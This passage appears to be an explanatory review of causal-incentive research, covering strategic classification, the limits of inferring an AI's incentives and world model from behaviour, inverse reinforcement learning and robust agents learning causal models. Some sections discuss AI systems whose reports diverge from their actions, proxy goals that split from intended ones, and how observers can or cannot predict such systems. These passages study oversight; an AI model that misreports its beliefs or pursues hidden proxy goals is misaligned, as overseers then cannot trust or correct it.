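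One might conclude that a designer who wants improvement should simply reward the features that cause the label. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample. Let X be practice, let skill be Y = X + noise, and let a test score be Z = Y + noise. The classifier scores people by Z alone, and changing Z has no effect on skill. People can change their practice by a and their test score by b, and they maximise b minus the cost. The result depends on how the two changes interact:

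| Cost | Best a | Best b | Change in average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½(1.25a² + b² − ab) | 0.5 | 1.25 | +0.5 |
| ½(1.25a² + b²) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ½(1.25a² + b² + ab) | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 |

With the first cost function, practising makes it easier to raise the test score. Someone who raised only their score would choose b = 1 and have a net gain of 0.5, while someone who also practises has a net gain of 0.625. So the classifier incentivises improvement although it uses only a non-causal feature. With the last cost function, practice and test preparation compete, as they would if people had only their evenings for both, and people become less skilled. The causal graph, the data and the classifier are the same in all three rows.

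In this model, practising doesn't raise the test score by itself, because each feature changes only when people act on it directly. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) let a change in one feature also change the features it causes. In their medical example, a better diet lowers cholesterol, and both affect the risk of heart disease. People who need to lower their cholesterol can improve their diet or take medication. Both reduce the risk, so both are improvements, but a doctor may prefer the diet because medication can have serious side effects. Efthymiou and colleagues therefore distinguish the features a designer wants people to change from the features that are causes. They also find that people who are unsure how the classifier works tend to put effort into features they expect to matter a lot and are fairly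 certain about, which may not be the ones the designer prefers.

All of these results assume that people respond to the classifier at least approximately in their own interest. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) questions that assumption and considers people who may be badly informed, may not act strategically or may not maximise anything. A designer who knew every cause and every cost could still get the incentives wrong by misjudging how people behave.

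### How much the theorem proves

The theorem shows that success at designing incentives would solve a problem of causal discovery, but it doesn't rule out success. Miller and colleagues say their results are "not hardness results per se", since they add no obstacle beyond the known limits of causal inference. Podimata describes designing good incentives as equivalent to identifying the causal model, but the proof shows only that someone who can design good incentives can find the arrows. Someone who knew all the arrows might still not know how strong each effect is, and might therefore choose a bad classifier.

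The oracle also has to be right every time, including when it reports failure. This matters in the example with two variables, where a company that knew nothing about causes could still reward contributions. Its rule would raise skill if any rule could, and otherwise the only harm would be the applicants' wasted effort. The company would need causal knowledge only to find out whether the rule had raised skill.

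With more variables, the same guess can backfire. Suppose the company also records W, the time each applicant spends programming, and that skill equals W − 0.5X plus noise, because contributors lose some of their time to chores such as answering bug reports. X and W are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. If contributing leads people to program more, an extra unit of contributions raises W by 0.8, so it raises skill by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If programming more leads people to contribute, an extra unit of contributions doesn't change W, so it lowers skill by 0.5. Both cases produce the same data, but if people can change only their contributions, any rule that raises average skill in one case lowers it in the other. The company therefore can't choose a rule that is sure to raise average skill without knowing which way the arrow between X and W points.

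### Finding the direction from data alone

The theorem's requirement is easier to meet when the directions of the causal arrows are easier to find, and sometimes ordinary data are enough to find them. Suppose that skill equals contributions plus independent noise, and that both contributions and noise are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At every level of contributions, skill covers a range of width 1. But people with a skill of 1 can have any level of contributions, while people with a skill of 0.1 must have contributions between 0 and 0.1. So we can't write contributions as a function of skill plus independent noise, and only an arrow from contributions to skill fits a model of this form.

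Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) prove in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* that, under mild conditions, the joint distribution of an additive noise model determines its whole graph. When the noise is normal, the exceptions are linear relationships, which are the only ones that can fit in both directions (*Causal Inference*, 2025). The example with a correlation of 0.6 is one of these exceptions. Additive noise models are also the family for which Miller and colleagues prove that their assumption holds. So in many of the cases that the theorem is known to cover, a designer could learn the arrows from data without an experiment.

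The designer would still have to assume that the noise is additive, which is a causal assumption. Without such restrictions, many different graphs fit the same data, and *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) lists only four families of models in which data are known to determine the graph. A non-linear model also usually stops being additive if an unrecorded variable lies between a cause and its effect, and real causes nearly always work through unrecorded steps. *Causal Inference* therefore suggests treating such models as approximations. Inferring the causal direction this way is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because it relies on a causal assumption as well as the data.

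### Finding the effects by experiment

A designer can also announce a rule and see what happens. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, point out that every published rule is an intervention, and that this avoids the difficulty Miller and colleagues identified. They assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of a person's features plus noise, that some features may be hidden from the designer, and that an action may change several features at once. In their method, the designer first publishes a rule that rewards nothing and records the average outcome. The designer then publishes one rule for each visible feature, rewarding only that feature, and records how much the average changes. With d visible features, this takes d + 1 rounds, or a single round if the designer tries the rules on separate groups of people.

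Their illustration is a car insurer that wants its customers to drive more safely. It can see whether customers own their car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Safety is the sum of two features, the licence and defensive driving. Customers can buy a car, which makes them drive more defensively to protect it, or learn to ride a motorcycle, which makes them more reckless. With the numbers in the paper, the four rounds would give these results:

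| The rule rewards | Response | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0 |
| Owning a car | customers buy cars and drive more defensively | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | none, because no available action affects it | 0 |
| Having a motorcycle licence | customers learn to ride and become more reckless | −1 |

The best rule weights the three features in the proportions 2, 0 and −1. It rewards owning a car, which has no direct effect on safety, and penalises having a licence, which itself makes people safer. The insurer has found this rule without learning which features are causes. It has learned how its rules affect safety, which is causal knowledge, but much less than the full graph. So designing incentives doesn't always require knowing the arrows that the theorem's oracle would reveal.

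Shavit and colleagues can also estimate the effect of each feature if all the features that affect the outcome are visible and people can change them in every direction. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) recovers causal effects in a related way. It uses changes in the published rule as instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only through the features. For example, if a new rule raised the company's average contributions by 1 and average skill by 0.6, each unit of contributions would raise skill by 0.6.

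While it experiments, the decision-maker has to use bad rules on real people and wait for the results of each round. Shavit and colleagues think experimenting is more practical for predicting whether someone will repay a loan soon than for predicting success over a whole career. Their method also assumes that new people arrive in every round.

### Causal assumptions in later work

Much of the later work assumes the causal knowledge instead of learning it. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) assume they know which features affect the outcome and which are only correlated with it. They aim to keep predictions accurate when people change their features, which may also change the outcomes.

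Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) show in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that knowing which features are causal can be valuable. They prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors once people have adapted to it. For example, suppose an applicant is qualified if x + u is at least 0, where x is a causal feature and u is a hidden trait equal to −1 or +1. Anyone with x of at least 1 is qualified whatever u is, and anyone with x below −1 is unqualified. Suppose also that the classifier accepts only people with x of at least 1, and that people are willing to raise x by up to 2 to be accepted. Then everyone who starts between −1 and 1 will move up to 1 and be qualified, and everyone still below 1 will be unqualified. A classifier that also rewarded a non-causal feature could make errors, because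 people might change that feature instead of raising x.

Two other papers from 2026 make opposite assumptions about what happens when people change their features. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues) needs no list of causal features, because it assumes that the relationship between features and outcomes in the original data still holds after people adapt. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong) assumes that people's changes never affect their outcomes. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the first assumption means that the arrow runs from contributions to skill, so an extra unit of contributions raises skill by 0.6, while the second means that it runs from skill to contributions, so an extra unit has no effect on skill. Each assumption is reasonable in some settings, but we can't tell from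 the data which one applies. The first paper doesn't use a causal model to separate improvement from gaming, and leaves that to future work.

Costs still matter after an assumption has settled the causal question. Bong considers an agency that treats everyone whose predicted benefit is above some threshold. In one numerical example, people in one group can raise their predicted benefit 0.90 above their true benefit, while people in a second group, who face higher costs, can raise theirs by only 0.35. A common threshold of 0.90 excludes everyone whom the treatment would harm, but it also excludes people in the second group whose true benefit is between 0 and 0.55. Separate thresholds of 0.90 for the first group and 0.35 for the second would exclude only the people whom the treatment would harm.

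### From designing incentives to inferring them

Miller and colleagues study the incentives that a classifier creates for the people it classifies. By contrast, they describe the 2019 work on influence diagrams as a study of the decision-maker's incentives, such as which features it has reason to use.

The mathematics also differs, because in the good incentives problem the designer can predict what people will do without any causal knowledge. A person's utility is the classifier's score minus the cost, and the designer knows both. The company's applicants add one unit of contributions whether contributions cause skill or skill causes contributions. The designer needs causal knowledge to predict how this affects skill, which isn't part of the applicants' utility. Applicants have no instrumental control incentive on skill in either case, because no path runs from their decision through skill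 to their score. So the theorem isn't directly about any of the four main incentive concepts. The closest concept in the theory of incentives is Carey's impact incentive, which covers side effects.

The two explanations do differ in one of those concepts, value of control, which the theorem doesn't use. If skill causes contributions, skill has value of control, because an applicant who could set their own skill would get a higher score. It has none if contributions cause skill, because changing skill then wouldn't raise the score.

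The theorem also assumes the designer has less information than version 3 of the general claim allows. The designer knows what people are rewarded for, what each change costs them and how the variables were distributed before anybody adapted. This corresponds to version 2, in which we know the reward function and the joint distribution under a single policy. Someone who knew the outcome of every policy would know the average skill after every possible adaptation and could calculate I(f) directly. The theorem therefore doesn't support version 3, and the evidence for that version has to come from pairs of environments such as the two recommender platforms and the two towns.

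The proof doesn't require the agent to be a person. If we replace the applicant with an AI system and the classifier with its reward function, the theorem applies to a developer who wants the system to raise some quantity that the reward doesn't measure. A developer who could always find a reward that achieves this, or tell that none exists, would know which way the causal arrows point. This is relevant to AI safety, but the theorem is about choosing a reward, whereas Everitt and colleagues' claim is about inferring what an agent with a known reward has an incentive to do. They list an extension to other types of incentive as future work, but nobody appears to have published it.

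## Can incentives be inferred by watching the agent in one environment?

In general, an agent's incentives can't be inferred from its behaviour in one environment, even if the agent is highly competent and we know how every decision turns out. The behaviour shows which decisions the agent prefers in that environment. If the environment changed, the agent's decisions would depend on what it expected the change to do, and agents with different expectations can behave identically until then. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much uncertainty remains after observing the behaviour.

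Here the analyst may know the environment perfectly and still be unsure how the agent models it, whereas in the examples of the two recommender platforms and the two towns, the analyst was unsure about the environment itself.

### An agent with a hidden model

The observer sees the agent's decisions, the context of each decision, the resulting utility and any other recorded variables. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to an internal world model, which the observer can't see. They represent this model as a structural causal model. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities that follow from it, such as an 80% chance that a treatment will work. The model only has to account for the agent's behaviour, so none of this is a claim about what goes on inside the system.

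To learn anything about the hidden model, the observer needs some link between it and reality. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision d,

P̂(V | do(D = d)) = P(V | do(D = d)),

where P̂ stands for probabilities in the agent's model, P for the real ones and V for all the recorded variables. In plain words, the agent is right about the results of each of its possible decisions. Bellot and colleagues think this may be reasonable for a system that learned by reinforcement in that environment.

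The observer must also know these results, but a system that has stopped exploring doesn't produce the records needed to work them out. An observer with those records knows the reward and the outcome of every policy, which is the information that version 3 of the general claim allows.

### Two models of the same patients

The running example in the paper is an AI that chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1. The records show each patient's treatment, blood pressure (0 or 1) and outcome, and the utility is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it fails. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe:

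| Type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | works |
| 2 | 0 | fails | works |
| 3 | 0 | works | fails |
| 4 | 1 | works | works |
| 5 | 0 | fails | fails |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a grounded AI that must give every patient the same treatment will prescribe treatment 1.

Now suppose the AI has to treat people who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is 1 already. But the records contain no cases of types 2, 3 and 5 at that blood pressure, and the AI's model could fill the gap in different ways:

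| With blood pressure fixed at 1 | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for | Expected utility of treatment 0 | Expected utility of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | type 4 | types 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | types 2, 3, 4 and 5 | types 1 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the original records exactly, but the AI would keep prescribing treatment 1 with model 1 and switch to treatment 0 with model 2.

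The records aren't enough to determine the AI's incentives either. In both models, being able to fix blood pressure at 1 would raise the AI's best expected utility from 0.6 to 0.8. But the records also fit a third model, in which neither treatment works for anyone whose blood pressure differs from its usual value. In that model, changing blood pressure could never help, so blood pressure has no value of control.

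### When can we rule a decision out?

The preference gap between two decisions d and d* is the difference in expected utility between them, according to the AI's model, after the change:

Δ = E[Y | do(change), d] − E[Y | do(change), d*],

where Y is the utility and both expectations are conditional on the context. If Δ is positive, the AI prefers d. The observer can't compute Δ, but can work out its lowest and highest values across all the models that fit the records.

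An AI is weakly predictable if at least one decision is suboptimal in every such model, so we can be sure the AI won't make it. It is strongly predictable if all decisions but one can be ruled out this way. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decisions it rules out are the dangerous ones. In the medical example there are only two treatments, so weak and strong predictability are equivalent.

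Of the medical AI's patients, 40% have a blood pressure of 1 anyway, and treatment 1 works for all of them. Once the other 60% have a blood pressure of 1, it might work for anywhere from none to all of them, so its expected utility lies between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 works for half of the first 40%, or 20% of all patients, so its expected utility lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

- In the worst case for treatment 1, it scores 0.4 and treatment 0 scores 0.8, a gap of −0.4. Model 2 is such a case.
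- In the worst case for treatment 0, it scores 0.2 and treatment 1 scores 1, a gap of −0.8. Model 1 doesn't go that far, since its gap is −0.6, but a model in which treatment 1 also works for type 2 would.

Both limits are negative, so we can't rule out either treatment. The records are still informative, because with no information both limits would be −1.

Theorem 1 generalises this calculation to changes that fix any set of variables at known values z. In a context c, a grounded AI is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions d and d* for which

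u × a / (a + m)  >  (u* × a* + m*) / (a* + m*).

Here, a is the share of cases in the original environment, under decision d, in which the context is c and the variables already have the values z. The average utility in those cases is u, and m is the share of all cases in which the variables have other values. The starred letters are the same quantities under decision d*. The inequality requires d to beat d* even when every case missing from the records counts against d and in favour of d*. If it fails for every pair of decisions, we can't exclude any decision, because for each one some model that fits the records makes it at least as good as the alternatives.

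The condition is simpler without a context. If the variables have the values z in a share p of the original cases, whatever the decision, then d rules out d* only if d's success rate in those cases exceeds that of d* by more than (1 − p)/p. When p is 0.8, the lead must be more than 25 percentage points. When p is 0.5 or less, it would have to be more than 100 points, so no results could rule out any decision. In the medical example p is 0.4, so the observer could have known before seeing any outcomes that the AI would be unpredictable under this change.

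### Several environments, and changes nobody has specified

Observing the AI in other environments can help. Theorem 2 covers an AI that is grounded in several environments, each fixing some of the variables that the new environment will fix. For each decision, we can use whichever environment gives the tightest limit.

Suppose the new clinic will put everyone on a low-salt diet and fix their blood pressure at 1. In the original records, only 40% of patients have both, so we can't rule out either treatment. But if we also watched the AI in a trial where everyone followed the diet, and 80% of those patients had a blood pressure of 1, a lead of 25 points for one treatment in that group would let us rule out the other.

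Theorem 3 covers the opposite case, where the AI learns that something will change how blood pressure arises, but we don't specify the change and can't find it in the records. We then can't rule out any decision, whatever the AI did before. For instance, the change might switch every patient's blood pressure to the opposite level. No patient was recorded at the opposite of their own level, so the AI could expect any success rate between 0 and 1 from either treatment, and both limits on the gap fall to −1.

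Some knowledge of the new environment restores some predictability. In another version of the example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1. Both the AI and the observer know this figure but not the reason for it. Theorem 4 shows that, for patients with that blood pressure, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least −0.55. It gives no useful limit for treatment 0. The limits from Theorem 4 may be looser than necessary, unlike those from Theorem 1.

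### Does the AI see its own decisions as unfair or harmful?

Bellot and colleagues also ask what an observer can infer about the AI's view of its own decisions. They adapt the fairness test by Kusner and colleagues to compare utilities instead of decisions. The test measures how much the average utility of people in group 0 would change, according to the AI's model, if they had belonged to group 1 and the decision had stayed the same. In the paper's terms, the AI intends to be fair if this change is always zero.

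Theorem 5 shows that we can't tell from an AI's behaviour whether it considers its decision fair. If people in group 0 have an average utility of 0.7, the same people might have had an average anywhere from 0 to 1 in the other group, so the difference lies between −0.7 and +0.3. This range always includes zero, so we can never conclude that the AI considers its decision unfair, and it always has a width of 1, so we can never conclude that the AI considers its decision nearly fair either.

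A different standard, direct discrimination, is based on what would happen if only the person's group changed and every other variable stayed fixed. The paper's appendix derives limits on how much the AI would expect the utility to change in that case. Because the two groups' shares of the population can't add up to more than 1, the range between these limits always includes zero and is never narrower than 1. So the records can't show that the AI believes it is discriminating, or that it believes any discrimination is small.

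Perceived harm is easier to pin down. A decision harms somebody, on the definition in the paper, if they would have been better off under a baseline decision. If outcomes are simply good or bad, the expected harm is the probability that a person would have done well under the baseline but does badly under the decision. When the decision succeeds at a rate s and the baseline at a rate b, this probability satisfies

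max(0, b − s) ≤ harm ≤ min(b, 1 − s).

With treatment 0 as the baseline, the share of patients harmed by treatment 1 is between 0 and 0.4. The actual share is 0.2, because only type 3 in the table of patients is harmed. With treatment 1 as the baseline, the share harmed by treatment 0 is between 0.2 and 0.6, so a grounded AI must believe that treatment 0 harms at least one patient in five.

Theorem 6 as printed gives different limits, with min(b, s) as the upper limit. This is evidently an error, because if the decision always failed and the baseline always worked, everyone would be harmed, but the printed upper limit would be zero. The two versions happen to agree for treatment 1.

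### Weaker and stronger assumptions

A real AI is unlikely to be right about every probability, so approximate grounding lets its probabilities differ from the real ones by up to a set amount. Bellot and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.1 in the probability of any event. Using random sampling to search for the worst case, they found that this lowered the limits from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The exact limits are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9. An AI might also fail to notice small differences in utility, in which case we can rule out a decision only if another one beats it by more than the smallest difference the AI notices.

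The AI may also be pursuing a different utility from the one we observe. Suppose it learned its own measure of health during training, and we know only that at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's. The limits then become −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, both limits fall to −1.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes this result as covering only proxy goals that remain correlated with the real one after the change. The calculation for the medical AI needs the correlation only in the original environment, but even that is an assumption about a goal nobody can see. The same paper proves that if two goals make the same policies optimal throughout training, a training method that doesn't favour one successful agent over another may produce an agent with either goal. For example,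 a system that has learned to label computer code as correct or incorrect may be predicting whether the code is correct or whether a human engineer would call it correct. Nobody can tell which until the system is tested on code whose faults the engineer would miss.

A causal assumption can determine which treatment the AI prefers. If nothing influences both blood pressure and the outcome, patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1 show how everyone would respond at that level. Treatment 1 would then work for everybody and treatment 0 for half, so the AI must prefer treatment 1. This assumption rules out models 1 and 2, because in both a patient's type affects blood pressure and the outcome.

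A weaker assumption can be enough. Bellot and colleagues consider a recorded variable that accounts for all the common causes. Suppose this variable is age, half of the patients with blood pressure 1 are young, and treatment 0 works for 80% of the young ones and 20% of the old ones. Once everyone's blood pressure is 1, the proportion of young patients is unknown but must be between 20% and 80%, so treatment 0 has an expected utility between 0.32 and 0.68, while treatment 1 still works for everyone.

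| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be wrong by 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Its goal is a proxy with 90% agreement on healthy patients | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The change is unspecified | −1 | −1 |
| Age accounts for all common causes | +0.32 | −0.68 |
| There are no common causes | +0.5 | −0.5 |

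We can predict the AI's choice only in the last two rows, where the number is positive. In both cases we added causal knowledge, which the AI's model must also contain. If the AI believes in a common cause that doesn't exist, the prediction may fail.

All these limits assume unlimited data and a world model without feedback loops. They also bound what is possible without estimating how likely it is. Bellot and colleagues contrast this with work by Bengio and colleagues, who assign a probability to each theory that might explain the data and use these to derive a probability of harm.

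### When the goal is unknown as well

In the medical example, the observer knows the utility, or something correlated with it, but is unsure about the model. Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts instead with the agent's behaviour and a description of its environment, and infers the reward function. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an application that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

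Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. At the extreme, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Researchers have known about this ambiguity since Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out its extent under the most common assumptions about how behaviour relates to reward. They note that the ambiguity matters little if the aim is only to imitate the agent. It matters much more if the aim is to find out what the agent wants.

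The inferred reward also depends on what the analyst assumes about the agent's beliefs. Suppose a driver regularly takes the slower of two roads. If she knows the travel times, she presumably likes the scenery. If she wrongly believes that road is faster, she may care only about time. Both explanations fit her trips, but they predict different choices if somebody shows her the real travel times.

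Without assumptions about an agent's beliefs, even opposite goals can explain the same behaviour. Mr Jones waters his lawn when the forecast is dry. He may want green grass and trust the forecast. Or he may want to ruin the grass and believe the forecast is wrong eight times in ten, so he expects rain after a dry forecast and waters the lawn to waterlog it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its world model from behaviour alone. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for joint simplicity never rules out all degenerate solutions.

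Grounding would exclude the second Mr Jones, because a grounded agent knows how often the forecast is right. It wouldn't help with the medical AI, whose models 1 and 2 are both grounded and share a goal. The two kinds of ambiguity are therefore separate, and an observer of a real system may face both.

Beliefs and utilities are also hard to separate in practice, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by values. A 50% chance of something worth 8 is as attractive as an 80% chance of something worth 5. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its method to language models, finds empirically that choices under uncertainty do little to separate beliefs from utilities at realistic sample sizes.

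### The true structure and the agent's model

So far, the theory of incentives has used one causal diagram both to describe the environment and to predict what the agent will do. If the agent's model of the environment may be wrong, these two uses may need different diagrams, so *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses one for the real environment and another for the agent's beliefs about it.

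An incentive is a property of the optimal policies in an environment, so the environment's true causal structure determines it. The agent's model of the environment determines which policy the agent chooses and what it would do with a new opportunity.

| Question about a variable X | What determines the answer |
|---|---|
| Would the agent do better if it observed X? | the true structure, and a grounded agent's model agrees |
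| Would the agent's decision change if X changed? | the agent's policy and the true causes of what it observes |
| Would the agent do better if it controlled X? | the true structure |
| Does the decision affect utility through X? | the true structure |
| Would the agent try to control X if it could? | the agent's own model |

Since the outcomes of every policy settle only value of information, even a grounded agent can be wrong about the other three incentive concepts.

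Suppose the recommender on platform B, where opinions don't affect clicks, has the model that fits platform A, where they do. That model is still perfectly grounded, because the two platforms have the same outcomes under every policy. If the company gives the recommender the tool that turns users into fanatics, it will use the tool to try to get a third click, but it won't get one. A correct diagram of platform B rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinions, but it doesn't rule out this behaviour unless the recommender's model has the same arrows as the diagram.

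The response incentive for neighbourhood is different. Suppose a grade predictor in the catchment town has a wrong causal model, in which families choose a school first and then move. It will still base its predictions on the school, and moving a child to the other neighbourhood would still change the child's school, so the error doesn't affect how the predictor responds to the move.

A false model can last a long time if the agent's own behaviour never produces evidence against it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) studies agents that fit their models to the data their own policies generate and then act optimally on those models. The recommender would discover its mistake only after using the tool.

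An analyst also cannot assume that a model recovered from an agent's behaviour matches the environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent doesn't perform reliably in the real environment, one can construct a model with incorrect dynamics in which the same policy performs well. The analyst therefore needs independent evidence of how well the agent performs in the real environment.

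### Asking the system or looking inside it

The observer could ask a language model to predict what happens when blood pressure is fixed at 1. Bellot and colleagues exclude such answers because a system's answers may not match its behavior.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) provides a test of whether a system acts on the beliefs it reports. If it does, its actions should depend on the facts only through those beliefs. Suppose an AI reports a 50% chance of infection for every patient, but prescribes antibiotics more often to those who are infected. It must be acting on information that its reports leave out, whatever its goal is. The test can expose a false report but can't prove that a report is genuine. It also covers only beliefs about present facts, so a system could pass it without revealing whether it has model 1 or model 2.

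Another approach is to examine the system's internal activity. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite the limits found by Bellot and colleagues as one reason for doing so. They gave a language model text versions of small mazes and asked it to reach a goal square. In some mazes a key opened a door on the way, and the model collected the key every time. In others there was no door, so the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. We can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the model mistakenly believed the key was useful or was drawn to keys for some other reason.

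Arghal and colleagues then trained separate programs, called probes, to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The map is evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't depend on interpreting its choices. But it only shows where the model places things. To predict the model's behaviour after a change, we would also need to know what it expects the change to cause.

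## Does watching the agent adapt to many environments supply the missing knowledge?

Watching an agent adapt can supply the missing causal knowledge, but only if the agent does well after a very wide range of changes to its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the best policies for all these changes together determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of the utility. Behaviour in a single environment usually gives only loose bounds on what an agent would do after a change. However, the theorem excludes tasks in which the decision affects utility by changing the environment, which are the tasks where an agent can have an incentive to control its environment.

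### Changes the agent must handle

The theorem is about local interventions, which replace each value v of a variable with f(v), where f doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples include fixing the variable at a constant, adding a set amount to it, and swapping yes for no. Richens and Everitt chose these interventions because we can define them without knowing the causal graph. An intervention that made Y depend on X, by contrast, would create a loop if Y already caused X.

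A mixture of interventions applies one of several interventions with set probabilities. For instance, it might make the weather dry with probability 0.7 and wet with probability 0.3. An agent's regret in an environment is the best attainable expected utility there minus the expected utility the agent achieves. The agent satisfies a regret bound δ if its regret is at most δ after every intervention under consideration.

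The agent knows which intervention has taken place, but it can't practise in the new environment. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment, and must assess their risks without first trying out decisions on them. Adapting to an unannounced change is at least as hard, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

### Three theorems

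The theorems rest on two assumptions about the task:

- The task is unmediated, which means that the decision affects utility directly and not through any other variable.
- The task is domain dependent, which means that no single policy is optimal for every distribution of the environment's variables.

The observer also knows the utility function and has a list of the relevant variables that includes all common causes.

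Theorem 1 shows that, for almost all environments that meet its assumptions, an agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility, including those the agent can't see. The exceptions are finely tuned. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of the utility, and not its average, never changes the best decision, so it can't be inferred from the policies.

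Theorem 2 assumes only that the agent's regret is at most δ, not that the agent is optimal. The observer can then recover an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

Theorem 3 proves the converse, that anyone with the causal model can work out the optimal policy after any of these interventions, for any utility function of the same variables. An approximately correct model is enough for low regret. For unmediated tasks, then, learning to adapt is equivalent to learning a causal model.

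This equivalence limits which systems can adapt so well. Suppose a system has learned only the joint distribution of two variables, and that distribution is consistent with either variable causing the other. The system isn't guaranteed to adapt to changes in both variables unless something else in its training or design determines the direction of causation.

### Finding an arrow from the point where a decision flips

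Richens and Everitt illustrate the method with a doctor who decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have disease X, disease Y or both. The doctor can't observe the diseases, so must treat everybody or nobody. Suppose pain relief is worth −2 to a patient with neither disease (because of its cost), 1 to a patient with one disease and 4 to a patient with both. Withholding it is worth 0. Half of the patients have X, half have Y, and two thirds of those with X also have Y, and vice versa. These figures fit X causing Y and Y causing X equally well.

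To find out how X affects Y, an observer can proceed as follows:

1. Give everybody X. The doctor now treats, because every patient has at least one disease.
2. Find another intervention after which the doctor doesn't treat, such as removing both diseases from everybody.
3. Mix the two, applying the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Raise q from zero until the doctor starts to treat.
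4. At that point, treating and not treating are equally good, which gives an equation for the unknown probability.

If p is the share of patients who have Y when everybody has X, the average benefit of treatment is 1 + 3p after the first intervention and −2 after the second. The decision therefore flips when

q(1 + 3p) − 2(1 − q) = 0.

If the doctor switches at q = 0.4, then p is two thirds. Three more interventions complete the picture:

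| Intervention | Mixed with | Flips at, if X causes Y | Flips at, if Y causes X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody has X | nobody has either disease | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Nobody has X | everybody has both | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Everybody has Y | nobody has either disease | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Nobody has Y | everybody has both | 0.89 | 0.80 |

When X causes Y, the first two flips imply that two thirds of patients have Y if everybody has X, and one third if nobody does. The last two imply that half of patients have X whatever happens to Y. The observer learns all this from whether the doctor treats, without seeing any diagnoses.

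For larger graphs, the method works backwards from the utility. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent able to control the utility despite disturbances must know how the utility's direct causes affect it, then what affects those causes, and so on upstream.

The general proof also requires hiding some of the agent's observations. Richens and Everitt count this as a local intervention, but that stretches their definition, because hiding an observation changes what the agent sees and not the value of any variable.

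The two towns show why hiding observations can matter. In the catchment town a child's neighbourhood determines the school, and in the free-choice town the school determines the neighbourhood. A predictor that sees the school will always predict a pass for school 1 and a fail for school 0, whatever we do to neighbourhoods, so watching it adapt can't tell us which town it is in. Domain dependence excludes this task. But suppose the predictor can't see the school, and we either move everyone to neighbourhood 1 (with probability 0.6) or put everyone in school 0 (with probability 0.4). A student then has a 60% chance of passing in the catchment town, where the best prediction is a pass, and a 30% chance in the free-choice town, where the best prediction is a fail. The predictor's adaptation therefore distinguishes two towns that looked identical under every policy.

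### Agents that make mistakes

An imperfect doctor may switch a little too early or too late. Suppose we see the switches at 0.40 and 0.80 but know only that the doctor's regret is at most 0.2. The share of patients with Y then lies between 50% and 83% when everybody has X, and between 25% and 42% when nobody does. These ranges don't overlap, so we can still be certain that X affects Y. If the regret could be as high as 0.5, the ranges would be 25% to 100% and 13% to 54%. These overlap, so we would have to leave out the arrow from X to Y.

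Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. An arrow always joined the two variables, so guessing its direction would succeed half the time. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method still found the correct direction in about 90% of environments. The error rate appeared to grow more slowly than the regret.

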